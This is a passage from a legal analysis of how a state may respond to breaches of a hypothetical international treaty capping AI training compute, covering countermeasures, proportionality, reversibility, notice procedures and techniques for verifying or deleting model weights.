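Of the two grounds, only countermeasures are available to A after a minor breach, such as the late declaration or, on the better view, the 2% overrun. They must still be proportionate, so A might withhold its own declaration for a while, but it could hardly bar every inspection over a week's delay.

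A may also withhold performance of obligations unrelated to AI, such as a duty to let B's airline land. In the 1980s Willem Riphagen, who then led the Commission's work on state responsibility, proposed a separate category of "reciprocal countermeasures", in which a state stops performing the same obligation that the other state broke, or one directly connected with it. The Commission rejected the proposal in 1992, and the final Articles make no such distinction.

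*Countermeasures* gives several reasons for not confining states to a response in kind. The injured state may have already performed its own obligations, or the broken promise may have bound only the other state. And no state should answer some breaches in kind, such as violations of human rights. An AI treaty could easily produce the first problem. If A had already given B its chip designs in exchange for five years of inspections, and B then closed its sites to inspectors, A would have nothing left to withhold under that treaty.

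Choosing a related obligation is still safer, because a tribunal is more likely to find the response necessary and proportionate. Other treaties may also limit what A can do. WTO members need the organisation's authorisation before they suspend trade concessions because another member has not complied with a WTO ruling. The law is unsettled on whether they may stop performing WTO obligations in response to a breach of an unrelated treaty, which the European Communities called a difficult question in the Mexican case.

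### What a state may never withhold

Article 50 lists six kinds of obligation that a countermeasure may not affect, however serious the breach. Four protect fundamental values, and the other two preserve the states' ability to talk to each other and settle the dispute.

The first is the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. In June 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig working for Guyana's licensee to leave disputed waters within 12 hours or face the consequences. Suriname later argued that the order was a lawful countermeasure. The arbitrators in *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007) found that the order was a threat of force, and that no countermeasure may involve force.

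If B trained a model above the cap, A therefore could not bomb the data centre as a countermeasure, or threaten to do so. Article 60 would not help either, because ending an AI treaty does not release a state from the Charter. A would need a different legal basis, such as authorisation by the UN Security Council or self-defence against an armed attack. Training a model is not in itself an armed attack, even if the treaty forbids it and the model is dangerous. (Some draft AI treaties would authorise force in advance, which raises separate problems.)

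The law is less clear on sabotage by computer. An operation that made B's cooling systems fail and burned down the building would probably count as force, because its effects would resemble those of a bomb. If the operation only interrupted the training run, A could argue that it involved no force and only violated B's sovereignty, a violation that may be excused as a countermeasure. States disagree about which of these operations count as force.

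Countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights either. If engineers from B were working in A, A could not jail them without trial to pressure their government. In 1997 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights warned governments to distinguish between pressuring a country's ruling elite and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people.

Article 50 also protects humanitarian obligations that prohibit reprisals, following a similar exception in Article 60. After its war with Ethiopia, Eritrea relied on this rule to argue that Ethiopia could not justify suspending exchanges of prisoners of war as a countermeasure. In 2003 the commission hearing the two states' claims considered the argument legally sound, but it did not find that Ethiopia had broken its duty to return prisoners.

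The fourth kind covers other peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. These are the few rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement, so a single state cannot set them aside on its own.

A state must also respect any applicable procedure for settling disputes. The leading case is between India and Pakistan. In 1971 hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and blew it up, and India then barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace. Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which could hear disputes under two aviation treaties. India replied that the treaties were no longer in operation between the two countries, partly because Pakistan had broken them, and that the Council therefore had no authority to hear the complaint.

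The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1972. It held that a state could not disable a clause on disputes merely by suspending the treaty that contained it, because one purpose of such a clause might be "to enable the validity of the suspension to be tested". Otherwise any state could avoid a hearing by declaring that the treaty no longer applied. India had relied on the suspension and termination of treaties, but the Commission applied the same reasoning to countermeasures. The example agreement has no clause on disputes, so the rule doesn't protect B. If the agreement had sent disputes to arbitration, A would have had to take part, even while withholding performance of other obligations.

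The last kind is the inviolability of diplomats, consular officials, and their premises and documents. The Commission feared that without this protection, these people would become "resident hostages" for their government's conduct. A may not search B's embassy for evidence of the training run or seize the embassy's computers, but it may expel B's diplomats or break off relations, since diplomatic law already permits that. Whether inspectors have the same protection depends on the agreement under which they are sent. If they worked for an international organisation, A could not justify mistreating them as a countermeasure against B, because A would owe the organisation a duty to protect them.

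### The old plea of non-performance

Some lawyers believe that the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the plea of non-performance that Greece tried in 2011, is a third ground alongside Article 60 and countermeasures. It lets a party withhold performance only of an obligation that matches the one the other party has failed to perform.

Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that every clause of a treaty has the force of a condition, so a violation by one side releases the other. In a 1937 case about water from the river Meuse, Belgium argued that the Netherlands had built works that violated a treaty and so could not rely on it. The court found no Dutch violation and did not rule on the argument, but Judge Dionisio Anzilotti, dissenting, called the principle behind it "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that it had to apply between states.

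A government might want to use this ground because it would have fewer conditions. Greece argued that it covered breaches too small for Article 60, and that a state could use it without giving notice or proving anything beforehand. On that view, A could stop sending declarations as soon as B stopped.

That freedom was one of Simma's main objections. In national law, a party that wrongly withholds performance can be taken to court, but states often have no court to go to, which leaves the plea open to abuse. He also based his view that Article 60 is complete on Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention. He thought countermeasures could deal with minor breaches. In 1970 he had favoured keeping a modest version of the plea for breaches that were not material, but by 2011 he doubted that it made sense to free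 reactions to small violations from the procedures that govern reactions to large ones.

The Commission's position leaves room for disagreement. In 1999 James Crawford, who led its final work on the Articles, proposed a narrow version of the plea for cases where one state's breach had directly prevented another from performing. The Commission dropped the proposal. Its final commentary describes the plea as a feature of certain mutual obligations, not as a general excuse like countermeasures. This could mean the plea remains available wherever the parties made one promise conditional on another. A state relying on such a condition would say that its own performance was not yet due, which arguably does not suspend the treaty at all. But most treaties are bargains, so a government could describe almost any promise as conditional.

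Forlati (2012), in *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law*, defends a more limited role for the plea, as a response to *lawful* non-performance. Suppose an earthquake makes it impossible for B to admit inspectors for a year. *Force majeure* excuses B, so B has committed no wrongful act. A can therefore use neither countermeasures nor Article 60, yet it would apparently have to admit up to 12 inspections by B while carrying out none. A plea based on reciprocity could let A refuse B's inspectors until B admitted A's again. Simma's answer that countermeasures are available does not fill this gap.

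Other scholars are divided. Xiouri, in *The exceptio non adimpleti contractus in public international law*, treats the plea as distinct from both Article 60 and countermeasures. Pirim (2021), in *Andlaşmalar Hukuku ve Uluslararası Sorumluluk Hukukunun Kesişim Noktasında Exceptio Inadimplenti Non Est*, finds that no legal text contains the plea in its classical form, and regards Article 60 as a narrow version of it and countermeasures as a transformed one. *Non Adimpleti Contractus and a Problem of Overinclusiveness in International Law* argues that the plea exists, but that this is a problem because states already have other grounds for suspending treaties.

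A suspects B of cheating, so Forlati's version would not help it. The broader version might, but its legal status is unsettled.

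## How large may the response be?

Even if B has broken the training cap and A wants only to make it comply, A commits a wrongful act of its own if its countermeasure is too large. Article 51 of the ILC Articles requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account "the gravity of the internationally ...".

Governments dispute proportionality less than most conditions on countermeasures. The United States, which objected to several of the Commission's restrictions on countermeasures, accepted that a response must be necessary and proportionate, as Chatham House notes. According to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the WTO's Appellate Body relied on that acceptance in 2002 when it described Article 51 as a recognised principle of customary law.

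The size of the response depends mainly on the injury, which need not be financial, because Article 31 defines injury to include damage "whether material or moral". The gravity of the breach also matters. Suppose Y keeps X's fishing boats out of its waters for a month. X loses the same catch whether a port official misread the treaty or Y's cabinet planned the closure in secret, but the planned closure is graver and justifies a stronger response.

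The commentary gives "the rights in question" a broad meaning that includes both the right Y violated and the rights Y would lose through X's response. A court may also consider how the response would affect other states.

Miron (2022), in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, describes proportionality as an approximate gauge that nobody can quantify, and adds that the gravity of some breaches, such as violations of human rights or of a state's territory, cannot be measured numerically.

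### From "out of all proportion" to "commensurate"

The early rule was looser. In October 1914, when Portugal and Germany were still at peace, Portuguese soldiers killed a German official and two officers at the fort of Naulila in southern Angola. German colonial troops from what is now Namibia then attacked six Portuguese border forts, as *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013) recounts. According to *Naulila 1914*, Kwanyama forces under King Mandume took advantage of the defeat to drive the Portuguese colonial army out of southern Angola.

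In the 1928 *Naulilaa* case, brought by Portugal, the arbitrators held Germany responsible. They left open whether a reprisal had to match the offence even roughly, but held that reprisals "out of all proportion to the act motivating them" were excessive and therefore unlawful. The attacks on the forts failed even this lenient test. Germany would have lost anyway, because the killings had followed from a misunderstanding and it had made no demand before attacking. The decision therefore rules out an extreme response without showing how much less would have been acceptable.

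The International Law Commission's 1996 draft kept the negative test, under which countermeasures must not be "out of proportion" to the gravity of the wrongful act and its effects on the injured state. The final 2001 version uses the positive term "commensurate", which the International Court of Justice had used in its 1997 Danube judgment. The Commission feared that a negative test would leave too much room for abuse, and it noted that other rules, such as those on self-defence, normally state proportionality positively.

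If one could value an injury at 10, a response worth 20 might not be "out of proportion", but it would hardly be "commensurate". The new wording therefore makes close cases harder for the responding state, though the test is still imprecise, as the Commission acknowledged.

### The Air France flights to Los Angeles

The most detailed ruling on the size of a response came from a dispute over which aircraft Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) could fly from London to Paris. Damrosch (1980), who was one of the American government's representatives in the arbitration, writes in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* that the case "began as a very small dispute".

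Under a 1946 agreement with France and an exchange of notes in 1960, American airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London, but they could not sell tickets for the London to Paris leg alone. According to the award in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), Pan Am flew the route on and off until March 1975. In February 1978 it told the French authorities that it would resume on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. The agreement regulated such changes of aircraft on French and American territory but did not mention third countries. The United States took this to mean that Pan Am could change aircraft in London, and France disagreed.

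France refused to approve the plan, and Pan Am flew anyway. On 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London with his passengers and freight still on board. Pan Am then suspended the service.

The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 9 May its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered Air France and a second French airline, UTA, to file their schedules, as a first step towards restricting them. On 31 May the Board issued an order that would stop Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, as long as France kept Pan Am off its route.

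The order never took effect, although the Commission's commentary describes the flights as suspended. On 11 July the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate, which required the Board to withdraw its orders at once. Until the award was due, Pan Am could fly with the change of aircraft on a limited number of days. Damrosch calculates that this was exactly half the days since the dispute had begun.

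France argued that the American response was disproportionate because Air France's right to fly to Los Angeles was undisputed, while Pan Am's right to change aircraft in London was disputed. It also argued that Air France would have lost far more money than Pan Am. The United States replied that the two services were roughly equivalent and that a state could withhold an undisputed right in response to the denial of a disputed one.

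The three arbitrators held that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach". They thought that comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, because France had taken a position of principle on changes of aircraft in third countries. That position mattered to the United States, which had built its aviation policy on agreements with many other states. Taking this into account, the tribunal found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". Neither government had supplied the evidence for a closer comparison, so the tribunal made only what it called "a very approximative appreciation". In a unanimous advisory finding, it concluded that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. It also held, by two votes to one, that Pan Am could change aircraft in London, provided the service remained continuous.

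Paul Reuter, the arbitrator France had appointed, joined the finding on the American response but wrote that one could still have "serious doubts" about its proportionality. He agreed that questions of principle count, but thought their weight depends on their probable effects. He also thought the tribunal should have assessed the whole dispute between the two governments, which was wider than the facts before it. Pan Am's original 1977 plan, for example, had involved a more complicated combination of services in London.

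Reuter's point about effects matters because a government can present almost any quarrel as a matter of principle. The tribunal's reasoning also favours states with many treaties. The United States could point to a worldwide network of aviation agreements that the French position might unsettle, but a small state with three such agreements could not have claimed as much.

### Why diverting the Danube was disproportionate

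In the Danube case, the importance of the rights at stake counted against Czechoslovakia, which had answered Hungary's breach by sending 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water through its own canal and power station.

The International Court of Justice held that the effects of a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the rights in question. Here, that meant Hungary's right to a fair share of a river that both countries used. In a 1929 case about the Oder, the court's predecessor had based the law of shared navigable rivers on the "perfect equality" of the states along them, and the court considered that modern law had extended this principle to uses other than shipping. Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its share by taking control of the Danube unilaterally. The diversion also continued to affect the ecology of the Szigetköz, the area beside the old riverbed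 in Hungary. Hungary's agreement to a diversion in 1977 made no difference, because it covered a joint project and not a unilateral diversion on this scale. Slovakia had to compensate Hungary for the damage.

In assessing proportionality, the court never valued the injury that Hungary's breach had caused, which is strange because the test starts with that injury. Liyu Feng, in Völkerrechtsblog's *(Re)focusing Equality* (2025), complains that the judges did not explain why they considered only the shared nature of the river, or whether every unilateral measure affecting a shared river would be disproportionate. The reasoning may be brief partly because Slovakia mainly argued that the diversion had not broken the treaty, and put forward countermeasures only as an alternative defence. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin* (1997) argues that Czechoslovakia was "fully entitled" to operate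 the diversion as a countermeasure for as long as Hungary persisted in its breach.

Feng argues that the two rulings reflect a historical change. During the Cold War, she says, tribunals left states room to use countermeasures because they wanted to keep disputes from turning into armed conflict, but in the 1990s lawyers began to worry more about strong states coercing weak ones. Two cases are weak evidence of such a change, and their facts explain much of the difference between the rulings. The United States had threatened to stop three flights a week, which it could have allowed again within days, whereas Czechoslovakia had diverted most of the water from an international river.

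### Matching the injury or securing compliance

Lawyers disagree about how to judge whether a response is proportionate. Some compare it with the injury, while others ask whether it is more than the responding state needs to make the other side comply.

Suppose Y's closure of its waters costs X's fishing fleet $2 million a year. Y is much richer than X and ignores every protest. X believes Y would reopen its waters only if X closed its airports to Y's airlines, which would cost Y $300 million a year. This response is far too large if the limit is the injury to X, but it may be lawful if the limit is what it takes to make Y comply, because nothing smaller would work.

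If Y is easy to persuade, the injury test instead allows the larger response. Perhaps Y needs one night-time landing slot at X's main airport, worth $500,000 a year, and would reopen its waters to keep it. A compliance test would then limit X to withholding the slot, while an injury test would let it withhold rights worth about $2 million.

Most descriptions of the rule tie the size of the response to the injury or the breach. Tilahun (2025), in *Proportionality of sanctions*, calls the basic test one of equivalence to the injury, with gravity and rights as further factors. Peters, in *Proportionality as a global constitutional principle*, describes the principle as a relation between one state's breach and another's permissible reaction. Franck (2011), in *Proportionality in International Law*, says it governs how far a state may go in countering a provocation. He had earlier explained,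 in *On Proportionality of Countermeasures in International Law* (2008), that such a limit is useful as a "brake on escalating cycles of transactional violence".

Enzo Cannizzaro, whose earlier book on proportionality the Commission cites, argued in 2001 that nobody can judge the size of a countermeasure without knowing its function. On his approach, a court first asks whether the responding state's aim is appropriate to the breach, and then whether the measure suits that aim. A state that only wants to restore the balance between two sets of obligations should withhold roughly what the other side withheld, while a state trying to overcome a determined refusal may need to do more. Federica Paddeu, whom Feng quotes, likewise sees proportionality as "a functional connection between the ends and the means". In 2001 the United States asked the Commission to include the degree of response needed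 to induce compliance among the factors, but the Commission did not adopt this wording.

The argument for a compliance test is that a countermeasure's only permitted purpose is to induce compliance. A response too weak to influence the other state doesn't serve that purpose, and a rich state could simply accept it and keep breaking the treaty. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's work on state responsibility until 1979, made a similar argument about self-defence. He wrote that stopping an armed attack may take more force than the attacker used, so the defence must be proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack.

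The danger is that the more the other side resisted, the more severe the permitted response would become. If Y held out against the closure of X's airports, X could claim that it needed harsher measures, and X would be the first to judge whether it did. Powerful states would benefit most, since they have the most to withhold.

The Commission's commentary uses both ideas together. A clearly disproportionate measure may show that the state wanted to punish, which is not a permitted purpose. But even a measure aimed at compliance must be commensurate with the injury, a limit the commentary calls "partly independent" of whether the measure was necessary. In the fishing fleet example, X may not close its airports, however obstinate Y is. If the landing slot would be enough, X may be wise to stop there, because a larger measure would raise doubts about its purpose.

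Tribunals have not consistently separated whether a countermeasure is necessary from whether it is proportionate to the injury. In the *Archer Daniels Midland* case, the arbitrators found Mexico's sweetener tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pressed the United States by other means that left investors' protections intact. They were testing whether the tax was necessary, not comparing it with Mexico's injury. In 2009, WTO arbitrators in a dispute over American cotton subsidies instead treated the purpose of countermeasures and their permitted level as separate questions. A government planning a response should therefore expect to face both tests and be able to show that it considered milder measures.

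### Does Article 60 limit the size of the response?

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does not require proportionality. Once a breach is material, the text does not tie the choice between suspension and termination to how serious the breach was.

Other rules may limit the response. The requirement of a material breach already excludes most trivial cases, especially if a tribunal reads it as strictly as the arbitrators did in the Croatian case. The duty of good faith may also count against a state that ends a large treaty over a breach that barely qualifies as material. An older idea was that the response should resemble the breach. Damrosch cites the American Law Institute's earlier restatement of foreign relations law, which allowed a state to suspend provisions that corresponded to the violated ones or were reasonably related to them. But the states that adopted the Vienna Convention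 did not write such a limit into Article 60, and the better view is that none applies to suspension once the breach is clearly material.

Oddly, A would therefore have to show that refusing six inspections as a countermeasure was proportionate, but after a material breach it could suspend the entire AI treaty without showing proportionality. The difference makes more sense from B's position, because suspension frees B from its obligations too. A countermeasure leaves B bound and can extend to unrelated treaties, which makes it easier to abuse.

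The choice of legal ground can therefore decide whether a response is lawful. In the aviation case, France and the United States argued about both reprisals and material breach. The arbitrators declined to distinguish between the two because the breach and the response both concerned air services under the same agreement. They then applied a proportionality test that the law of treaties would not have required.

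### The example agreement

Suppose A can prove that a company in B carried out the run of 3 x 10^27 operations and that B let it happen. A has lost the assurance that both countries are staying under the cap, and it faces a greater risk from whatever B can now do with the model, but it has no financial loss that a court could measure.

A lost assurance is hard to quantify, so this kind of breach does not fit easily into a test of equivalence. Tilahun observes that other wrongs that are hard to quantify, such as human rights violations, escape such a test. But an injury is not minor in law just because it has no price. Under the commentary, courts should consider the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects, and the arbitrators in the aviation case gave weight to a principle that went far beyond the airlines' losses. A can argue that the cap protects its national security and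 that a run three times the limit threatens the whole arrangement. Following Reuter, B would reply that a court must look at probable effects. If the model turned out to be no more capable than those A's companies already have, the added risk would be smaller than one would expect from the number of operations.

Withholding one quarterly declaration would almost certainly be proportionate. B would lose three months of information about A's computing clusters, but it could still send inspectors. The declaration also falls under the same treaty as the broken cap, so withholding it is safer than suspending an unrelated obligation. If B objected that such a mild step could not change its behaviour, that objection would concern the measure's purpose rather than its size.

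Refusing all inspections is harder to defend. A can argue that B has already destroyed A's confidence in the cap, so B should lose the same confidence in A. The aviation tribunal accepted similar reasoning when it held that the American measures restored the symmetry between the two sides. B's best reply is that it broke the cap, not the duty to admit inspectors. If B has let A's inspectors in throughout, A would be ending all of B's on-site checks while keeping its own. B could compare this with the Danube, where one state took what both had an equal right to share. The comparison is imperfect, since A would be closing its own buildings, not seizing a common resource. But B could strengthen its case by pointing out that a state which cannot inspect its rival may start preparing for the worst.

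Refusing all inspections is probably still a defensible response to a proved run of three times the cap, especially if B is also keeping A away from the site in question. It would almost certainly be an excessive response to a 2% overrun. A could lower the risk by starting with a smaller measure, such as refusing inspections only at its largest cluster or admitting six a year instead of twelve. It should also keep reviewing the measure. Tilahun points out that the existing rules deal poorly with measures that last for years and cause severe cumulative harm. If A refused all inspections for three years, B would miss up to 36 of them, and a response that began as proportionate might no longer be.

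A run of 3 x 10^27 operations by A would pass a purely numerical comparison, because it breaks the same obligation by the same amount. B could first reply that equal runs need not produce equal models. If A's engineers have better training methods, A could get a considerably stronger model from the same number of operations, and its response would then harm B more than B's breach had harmed A.

B's second argument is better. The injury to A is a higher risk, and another oversized model would not lower it. The treaty exists to keep such models from being built, so A's run would double the harm that the cap was meant to prevent. Other states would also face that danger, and a court may take their position into account. A could answer that B should not be the only state with such a model, and that parity would give B a reason to negotiate. Some strategists would find this persuasive. But A would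 have to explain why milder measures, such as withholding declarations and inspections, could not have put the same pressure on B. The arbitrators in the Mexican case would have pressed A on that point.

Matching the run is therefore the most doubtful of the three responses, although it is the closest to the breach in kind and in size. A larger run, such as one of 6 x 10^27 operations to make up for lost time, would be too large by either standard. If A's real aim is to train big models again, suspending the cap for material breach would suit it better, because A would not have to justify the size of its run. However, B would be free of the cap too.

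## Must the response be reversible?

Under Article 49(3) of the ILC Articles, a countermeasure must, "as far as possible", leave A able to resume performing its obligations. Article 49(2) allows A to withhold performance only "for the time being", and Article 53 requires A to stop the countermeasure as soon as B has ended its violation and made reparation.

These rules follow from the purpose of a countermeasure. A pressures B by offering to lift the measure if B complies, but the offer gives B no reason to comply if A cannot lift it. The commentary in *Countermeasures* therefore says that countermeasures should not create "new situations which cannot be rectified" whatever the other state does.

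The duty to choose reversible measures is not absolute, because some effects of countermeasures cannot be undone. The commentary gives the example of a duty to notify another state of an activity, since notice has no value once the activity is over. If X and Y have promised to warn each other of naval exercises and X holds one without warning as a countermeasure, X can announce its next exercise but cannot give useful notice of the one it has already held. Under the commentary, a state that can choose among several lawful and effective measures should pick one that allows performance to resume. Causing the other state irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not a permitted purpose of countermeasures.

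In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice stated the rule more firmly. It said that a countermeasure is lawful only if its purpose is to induce compliance, and that it "must therefore be reversible", without the qualifier "as far as possible". But the court had already found the diversion disproportionate, so it did not apply this condition, and the remark carries less weight than a ruling would.

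The court did not object to Czechoslovakia's preparations before October 1992, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached an agreement. A responding state may therefore openly prepare a drastic step, as long as it can still abandon that step.

### When the other side says it has complied

Article 53 does not specify who decides whether B has complied. The question came up at the WTO after the United States and Canada suspended trade concessions over a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. The European Communities changed their legislation, announced that they now complied, and argued that the suspension had to end. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the announcement was not enough. It cited Article 53 in support of its view that countermeasures may continue until the other state has ended its wrongful act "by fully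 complying".

B could find this standard very hard to meet. If reparation means deleting the oversized model, B has to convince A that no copy survives, and A could keep refusing inspections for years because it was not convinced. But A would be taking a risk, because Article 53 depends on whether B has complied, not on whether A believes B has. If B had deleted every copy and met its other obligations, A's continued refusal would be unlawful.

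### Suspending a treaty and ending it

The Commission modelled Article 49(3), the rule on reversible countermeasures, on Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which deals with suspension. While a treaty is suspended, both parties must refrain from "acts tending to obstruct the resumption" of its operation. If A suspended the inspection provisions, neither state could lawfully destroy the computing records that inspectors would need when they returned.

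It is less clear whether A may train a model above the cap while the cap is suspended. A has the better argument that it may, since Article 72 expressly releases the parties from performance, and suspending a prohibition would be pointless if the prohibited act remained unlawful. B could object that a stockpile of oversized models obstructs the treaty's resumption, because the cap exists to prevent such models. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be hard to reconcile with Article 72, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model, and a cap on new training would achieve much less when it came back into force.

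Termination carries no such duty, so a state that suspends a treaty to save it accepts a restriction that it would avoid by ending the treaty. Under Article 70, termination does not affect rights the parties have already acquired. A could therefore still claim reparation for B's breach.

This gives A some incentive to choose the harsher remedy, but only if it no longer wants the treaty. Termination would free B from the cap and end A's access to B's data centres, and the two states would have to negotiate a new agreement to restore either. A would also have to show a breach serious enough for termination, which is harder if a tribunal follows the Croatian award. In the Danube judgment, the court thought Czechoslovakia could have invoked Hungary's abandonment of the works as a ground for ending the treaty, but observed that this would not have brought the project nearer completion. Czechoslovakia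 wanted the dams, so it insisted on the treaty. A has the same reason to prefer suspension if it still wants B to stay under the cap.

### Which obligations can A resume?

Withholding declarations is the easiest measure to reverse. A can send the next one on time and hand over those it withheld, if it kept the records. B will get the information some months late, but most of the clusters will still exist by then.

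Inspections can resume too, but A cannot make up one that it refused. An inspector who enters a building in September cannot see what its chips were doing in March. The commentary's example of the late notice suggests that the law tolerates a loss of this kind. (The United States described its measures as reversible when it withheld data and inspections from Russia in 2023 under New START, a nuclear arms treaty.)

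A could reduce the loss by preserving evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that tap every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices compute a hash of all the traffic, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. An auditor who holds the hashes can later demand the original data and check it against them. If A kept such taps running and sent B the hashes, B could check the data from the missing months once the dispute was over.

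This would be only a partial substitute, because somebody trustworthy must make sure that nobody bypasses the taps. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes continuous monitoring of the cabling, the perimeter and everyone who enters. If A sent all the inspectors home, B would have no reason to trust the hashes, so A would have to leave some monitoring in place, perhaps by a neutral third state. The technology is also new. Cankaya calls his design a working draft, and he and his colleagues say that even a demonstration device still has to be developed, at roughly the cost of a few engineers for a few months.

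Training above the cap is much harder to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates how reversible setbacks to AI governance would be. He rates a state's refusal of international verification as reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as "Almost Impossible" to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to advanced AI development. Not every model trained with more than 10^27 operations would be dangerous in his sense, but his reasons apply to any large model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions.

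A's engineers could also use the oversized model's answers to train smaller models, each under the cap, which would survive the deletion of the original. *Position* (2026) describes a similar problem in copyright law, where a company that deletes unlawfully copied data may keep its advantage in the models and training methods that the data helped produce. It argues that breaking the rule can be worthwhile if a wrongdoer who is caught only has to give back what it took.

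The engineers' know-how is the one thing nobody can delete. It matters because better methods reduce the computing a model needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a much lower cap, cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year after a model was trained with 3 x 10^27 operations, developers could match it within the example agreement's cap. A could argue from this figure that its run would give it only a year's lead. But a strong model can do a great deal in a year, including speeding up research on its successor, and what the engineers learned would help them get more out of every later permitted run.

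### Sealing or deleting the weights

A might offer to train its model under supervision and destroy it once B complied. US regulators have ordered companies to delete models, as in the 2021 Everalbum case that *Position* cites, but that practice is little help here because regulators can investigate and punish a company that lies to them, and B has no such power over A.

Engineers can prove that a particular machine has been wiped. *Memory Wipes*, written by samdorey for the engineering firm Amodo, describes a method in which the machine has to fill its memory with data computed from a number the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for randomly chosen pieces and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept the model in place of some of the data would need at least 65,536 computing steps to recreate a missing piece, and the processor in the tests could manage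 only about 40,900 in that time. Amodo estimates from experiments on smaller systems that wiping one unit of a modern AI server would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the disks are included.

The method builds on *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software methods up to 2019 assumed that the machine was cut off from outside help during the test, since otherwise another computer could supply the answers. Bursuc and colleagues showed that the machine doesn't have to be cut off if its connection to any outside helper is slow.

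Amodo expects up to one gibibyte of memory on each machine to escape the wipe because the machine needs it to run. If each kept that much, a thousand machines could together hide about a terabyte, the size of a whole model. More importantly, the proof covers only the machines that were wiped, so it can't rule out that someone copied the weights to a drive a month earlier. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

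The alternative is to seal the weights in a guarded building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design that uses one-way data links to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. That design protects a model from outsiders, but B would worry about A's own government and companies. Barnett points out that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider.

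Supervision would therefore have to begin before the training did, with taps on the cables and guards whom both states trusted. A promise to delete the model, without supervision during the run, would not be enough. Supervising the run this way would bring it much closer to meeting Article 49(3), because A would have done most of what is currently possible to make it reversible. But A would have to admit observers to its most sensitive site during a dispute, and it would still keep the know-how.

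### Could A exceed the cap anyway?

A's best argument relies on the words "as far as possible". Suppose A has withheld its declarations for a year, refused inspections and closed its airports to B's airline, and B has still not deleted its model. Under the commentary, a state should prefer a reversible measure when it has a choice between effective ones, and A would say that it has no effective reversible measures left. A could add that the obligation at issue is a duty not to train above the cap, and that it can resume complying the day its run ends. The commentary also describes countermeasures as reversible "in terms of future legal relations", which suggests that physical consequences matter less.

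This reading is possible, but it could leave A better off than before the breach. If B gave in and deleted its model, A would have an oversized model and B would have none. B could do nothing to correct this, and the commentary says countermeasures should not create this kind of situation.

A would also struggle to show the run was effective. Its pressure on B comes mostly from the prospect of the run, and A can create that prospect without breaking the treaty. On the cluster described earlier, a run stays below the cap for about 290 days. A could declare the cluster, announce a run of 3 x 10^27 operations, begin it, and promise to stop short of the cap if B complied. Until it crossed the cap, A could still turn back, as Czechoslovakia could before October 1992. If B held out for those nine months, it is hard to see why it would give in once A had crossed the cap and had less to offer in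 return. A could still propose that both states delete their models, but neither could be sure the other had done so.

Article 49 permits countermeasures only to make B comply. A's government might argue that it needs a comparable model for its own protection, whatever B does. That could be a serious security concern, but it is a different aim, so an unsupervised run above the cap would probably be unlawful as a countermeasure, even if A had tried everything else first.

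## How much warning must the responding state give?

A must normally warn B before it withholds anything, whichever legal ground it chooses. To suspend or end the treaty under the Vienna Convention, A must give notice and then wait at least three months, or much longer if B objects. To take a countermeasure, A must first demand that B comply, but the ILC Articles set no minimum wait after that. Training a large model may take only a few months, so a countermeasure may be the only option A can use in time.

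### Notice under the law of treaties

Articles 65 to 68 of the United Nations convention set out the procedure for suspending or ending a treaty. A must send B a written notice that states what it proposes to do and why. A short note reserving A's rights would protect A against a claim of acquiescence, but it would not count as this notice because it proposes no measure. The three months run from the day B receives the notice.

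If B does not object in that time, A may carry out the suspension or termination by sending a second document. B may ask for proof of authority unless A's head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed that document. A may withdraw its notice at any time before it takes effect, so it can give notice early to put pressure on B and withdraw it if B opens its data centres.

If B objects, A may not simply go ahead. The two states must seek a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, including negotiation, mediation, arbitration and court proceedings. If they have found none within 12 months of the objection, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation under Article 66. The conciliation commission then has 12 months to report, and its conclusions are not binding. The Convention does not say whether A may act if B rejects them. China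 excluded Article 66 when it joined the Convention, as did the Soviet Union, whose membership Russia took over, so neither China nor Russia has to accept even conciliation.

A state accused of cheating will usually object, so A should expect to wait much longer than three months. In a case of "special urgency", which the Convention does not define, A may set a shorter deadline for objections. If B still objects, A must look for a peaceful solution as in any other case.

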